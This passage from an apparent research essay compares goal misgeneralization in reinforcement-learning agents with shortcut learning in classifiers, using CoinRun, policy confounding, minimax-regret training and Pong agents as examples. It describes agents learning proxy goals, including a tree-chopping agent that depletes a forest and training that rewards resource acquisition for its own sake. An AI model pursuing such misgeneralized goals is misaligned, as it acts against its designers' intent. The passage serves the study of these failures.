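Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that correlate consistently with reward, and they name spurious correlations between reward and features of the environment as one source of wrong goals. For instance, many real tasks require resources, so training may reinforce acquiring resources for its own sake. Their argument is clearest for agents with a separate reward model, which most current language models lack. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far these language models plan towards goals represented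 inside the network.

### Pursuing a goal and weighting a feature

People find it natural to attribute a goal to an agent that heads for the corner because it keeps correcting its course as the maze changes. A classifier gives one answer per image, and that answer has no effect on the next image, so it doesn't pursue anything. Calling the husky classifier's reliance on snow a goal seems to add nothing to calling it a shortcut.

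Shah, Varma and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a goal broadly, as a task that the behavior can be viewed as performing well. The model needs no internal representation of the goal and no desire for it. The drawback is that one pattern of behavior can fit many goals. In CoinRun, for example, the goals of running to the right and running to the wall produce the same behavior until someone makes the wall passable.

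*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a stricter test of what an agent intends. In CoinRun, the test is whether the agent would still run to the end of the level if it were certain to get the coin anyway. An agent trained with the coin always at the end would still run there, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end if the coin lies directly in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. This test has no equivalent for a classifier, which doesn't choose actions for their results.

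The parallel holds despite this difference because it is about what information the network has. In both cases, researchers can test whether the network represents the core feature in a usable form, and whether changing that feature alone changes the output. Terms such as "intend" are needed only for the further claim that an agent will adapt its behavior to reach a particular result.

### Where the weighting happens in an agent

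A classifier can weigh its finished features against each other only in the last layer, but an agent's network may choose between cheese and corner much earlier. By the last layer, the representation might encode only "go left", and a new last layer could not recover the cheese's position. A new last layer failed for the same reason in the linear model with a single hidden unit. The activations that Mini and colleagues edited lay about halfway through the network, and in CoinRun the actor and critic of one agent learned conflicting proxies. An agent therefore need not have a single component that stores its goal.

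An agent may have the ability, in the sense that matters here, even if retraining its last layer fails, because the intended goal may be available in a middle layer. Probes on each layer can help find it, as they can for classifiers when Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining falls short. A direct test would be to freeze a CoinRun agent, train only a new last layer on levels with coins in random positions, and compare the result with tuning the whole network. If the new last layer succeeded, that would show that the agent already had what it needed to find the coin.

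### Who supplies the balanced data

Both the diagnosis and the repair require situations where the core feature and the shortcut lead to different actions, and someone who knows which action is right. This is easy in CoinRun, because the designer knows that the coin is the goal. In the yellow line case, even a perfect record of training would not show whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, so any fix needs information from outside the training data.

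Shah, Varma and colleagues recommend more varied training but doubt that developers can foresee every kind of variety that will matter. Every training environment has features that never change. For example, an assistant that learned to book restaurants for its user's meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic would keep booking them during the pandemic. They also suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person whenever the models disagree, though this may mean asking too often to be useful.

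Agents add a difficulty that fixed datasets don't have, because an agent's own behavior determines what it observes. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls the result policy confounding. Suppose a signal at the start of an episode tells the agent which of two separate paths to take. The agent can later ignore the signal, because its position on a path reveals what the signal was. This shortcut works until something, such as a patch of ice, pushes the agent onto the other path. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a related case in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees. As it got better at chopping, it encountered a forest with few trees left, which its early lack of skill had prevented, and it kept chopping until almost none remained. A researcher who balanced the data at the start of training would have missed both cases.

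Choosing the training environments automatically may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual objective, maximizing the average reward over the training environments, with minimizing the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately optimizes the average reward but not when it approximately optimizes the worst-case regret. The two objectives differ much as ERM and group DRO do, except that the algorithm searches for environments in which the agent does badly, so nobody has to label the groups.

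In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly varied environments still learned the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. These methods still need some knowledge from the designer, because the reward must be correct in every environment the algorithm can generate, and the generator must be able to produce the situations in which the proxy fails.

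### When the ability itself rests on a shortcut

The parallel holds only if the shortcut misdirects an otherwise sound ability. In the video game Pong, the shortcut seems to be part of the ability. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes trained agents that estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports an agent that completely outplayed its opponent in the normal game but could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent.

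That paper compares the case with CoinRun, but the CoinRun agent does something else well, whereas the Pong agent does nothing well without a visible opponent. The Pong failure is therefore one of capability by either definition, although a shortcut caused it. Maps of which parts of the image mattered to the Pong agent highlighted the ball as well as both paddles, so the network may have had some information about the ball that it failed to use. If so, a failure to use a feature would look like a missing ability, and the diagnosis based on the table that matched classifiers to agents would be wrong.

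The condition that Shah, Varma and colleagues added can help distinguish a wrong goal from a missing ability, provided that researchers measure ability in the new situation. Winning the normal game shows only that an agent can play with the opponent in view. To test whether it can play without that cue, researchers could hide the opponent, tune the agent briefly, and compare it with an untrained network given the same number of games. If the tuned agent learns much faster, it already had some of the ability. To locate that ability, they could probe the frozen layers for the ball's height in games where the opponent's paddle does not follow the ball. This keeps the probe from relying on the paddle, just as a probe for birds must be kept from relying on the background.
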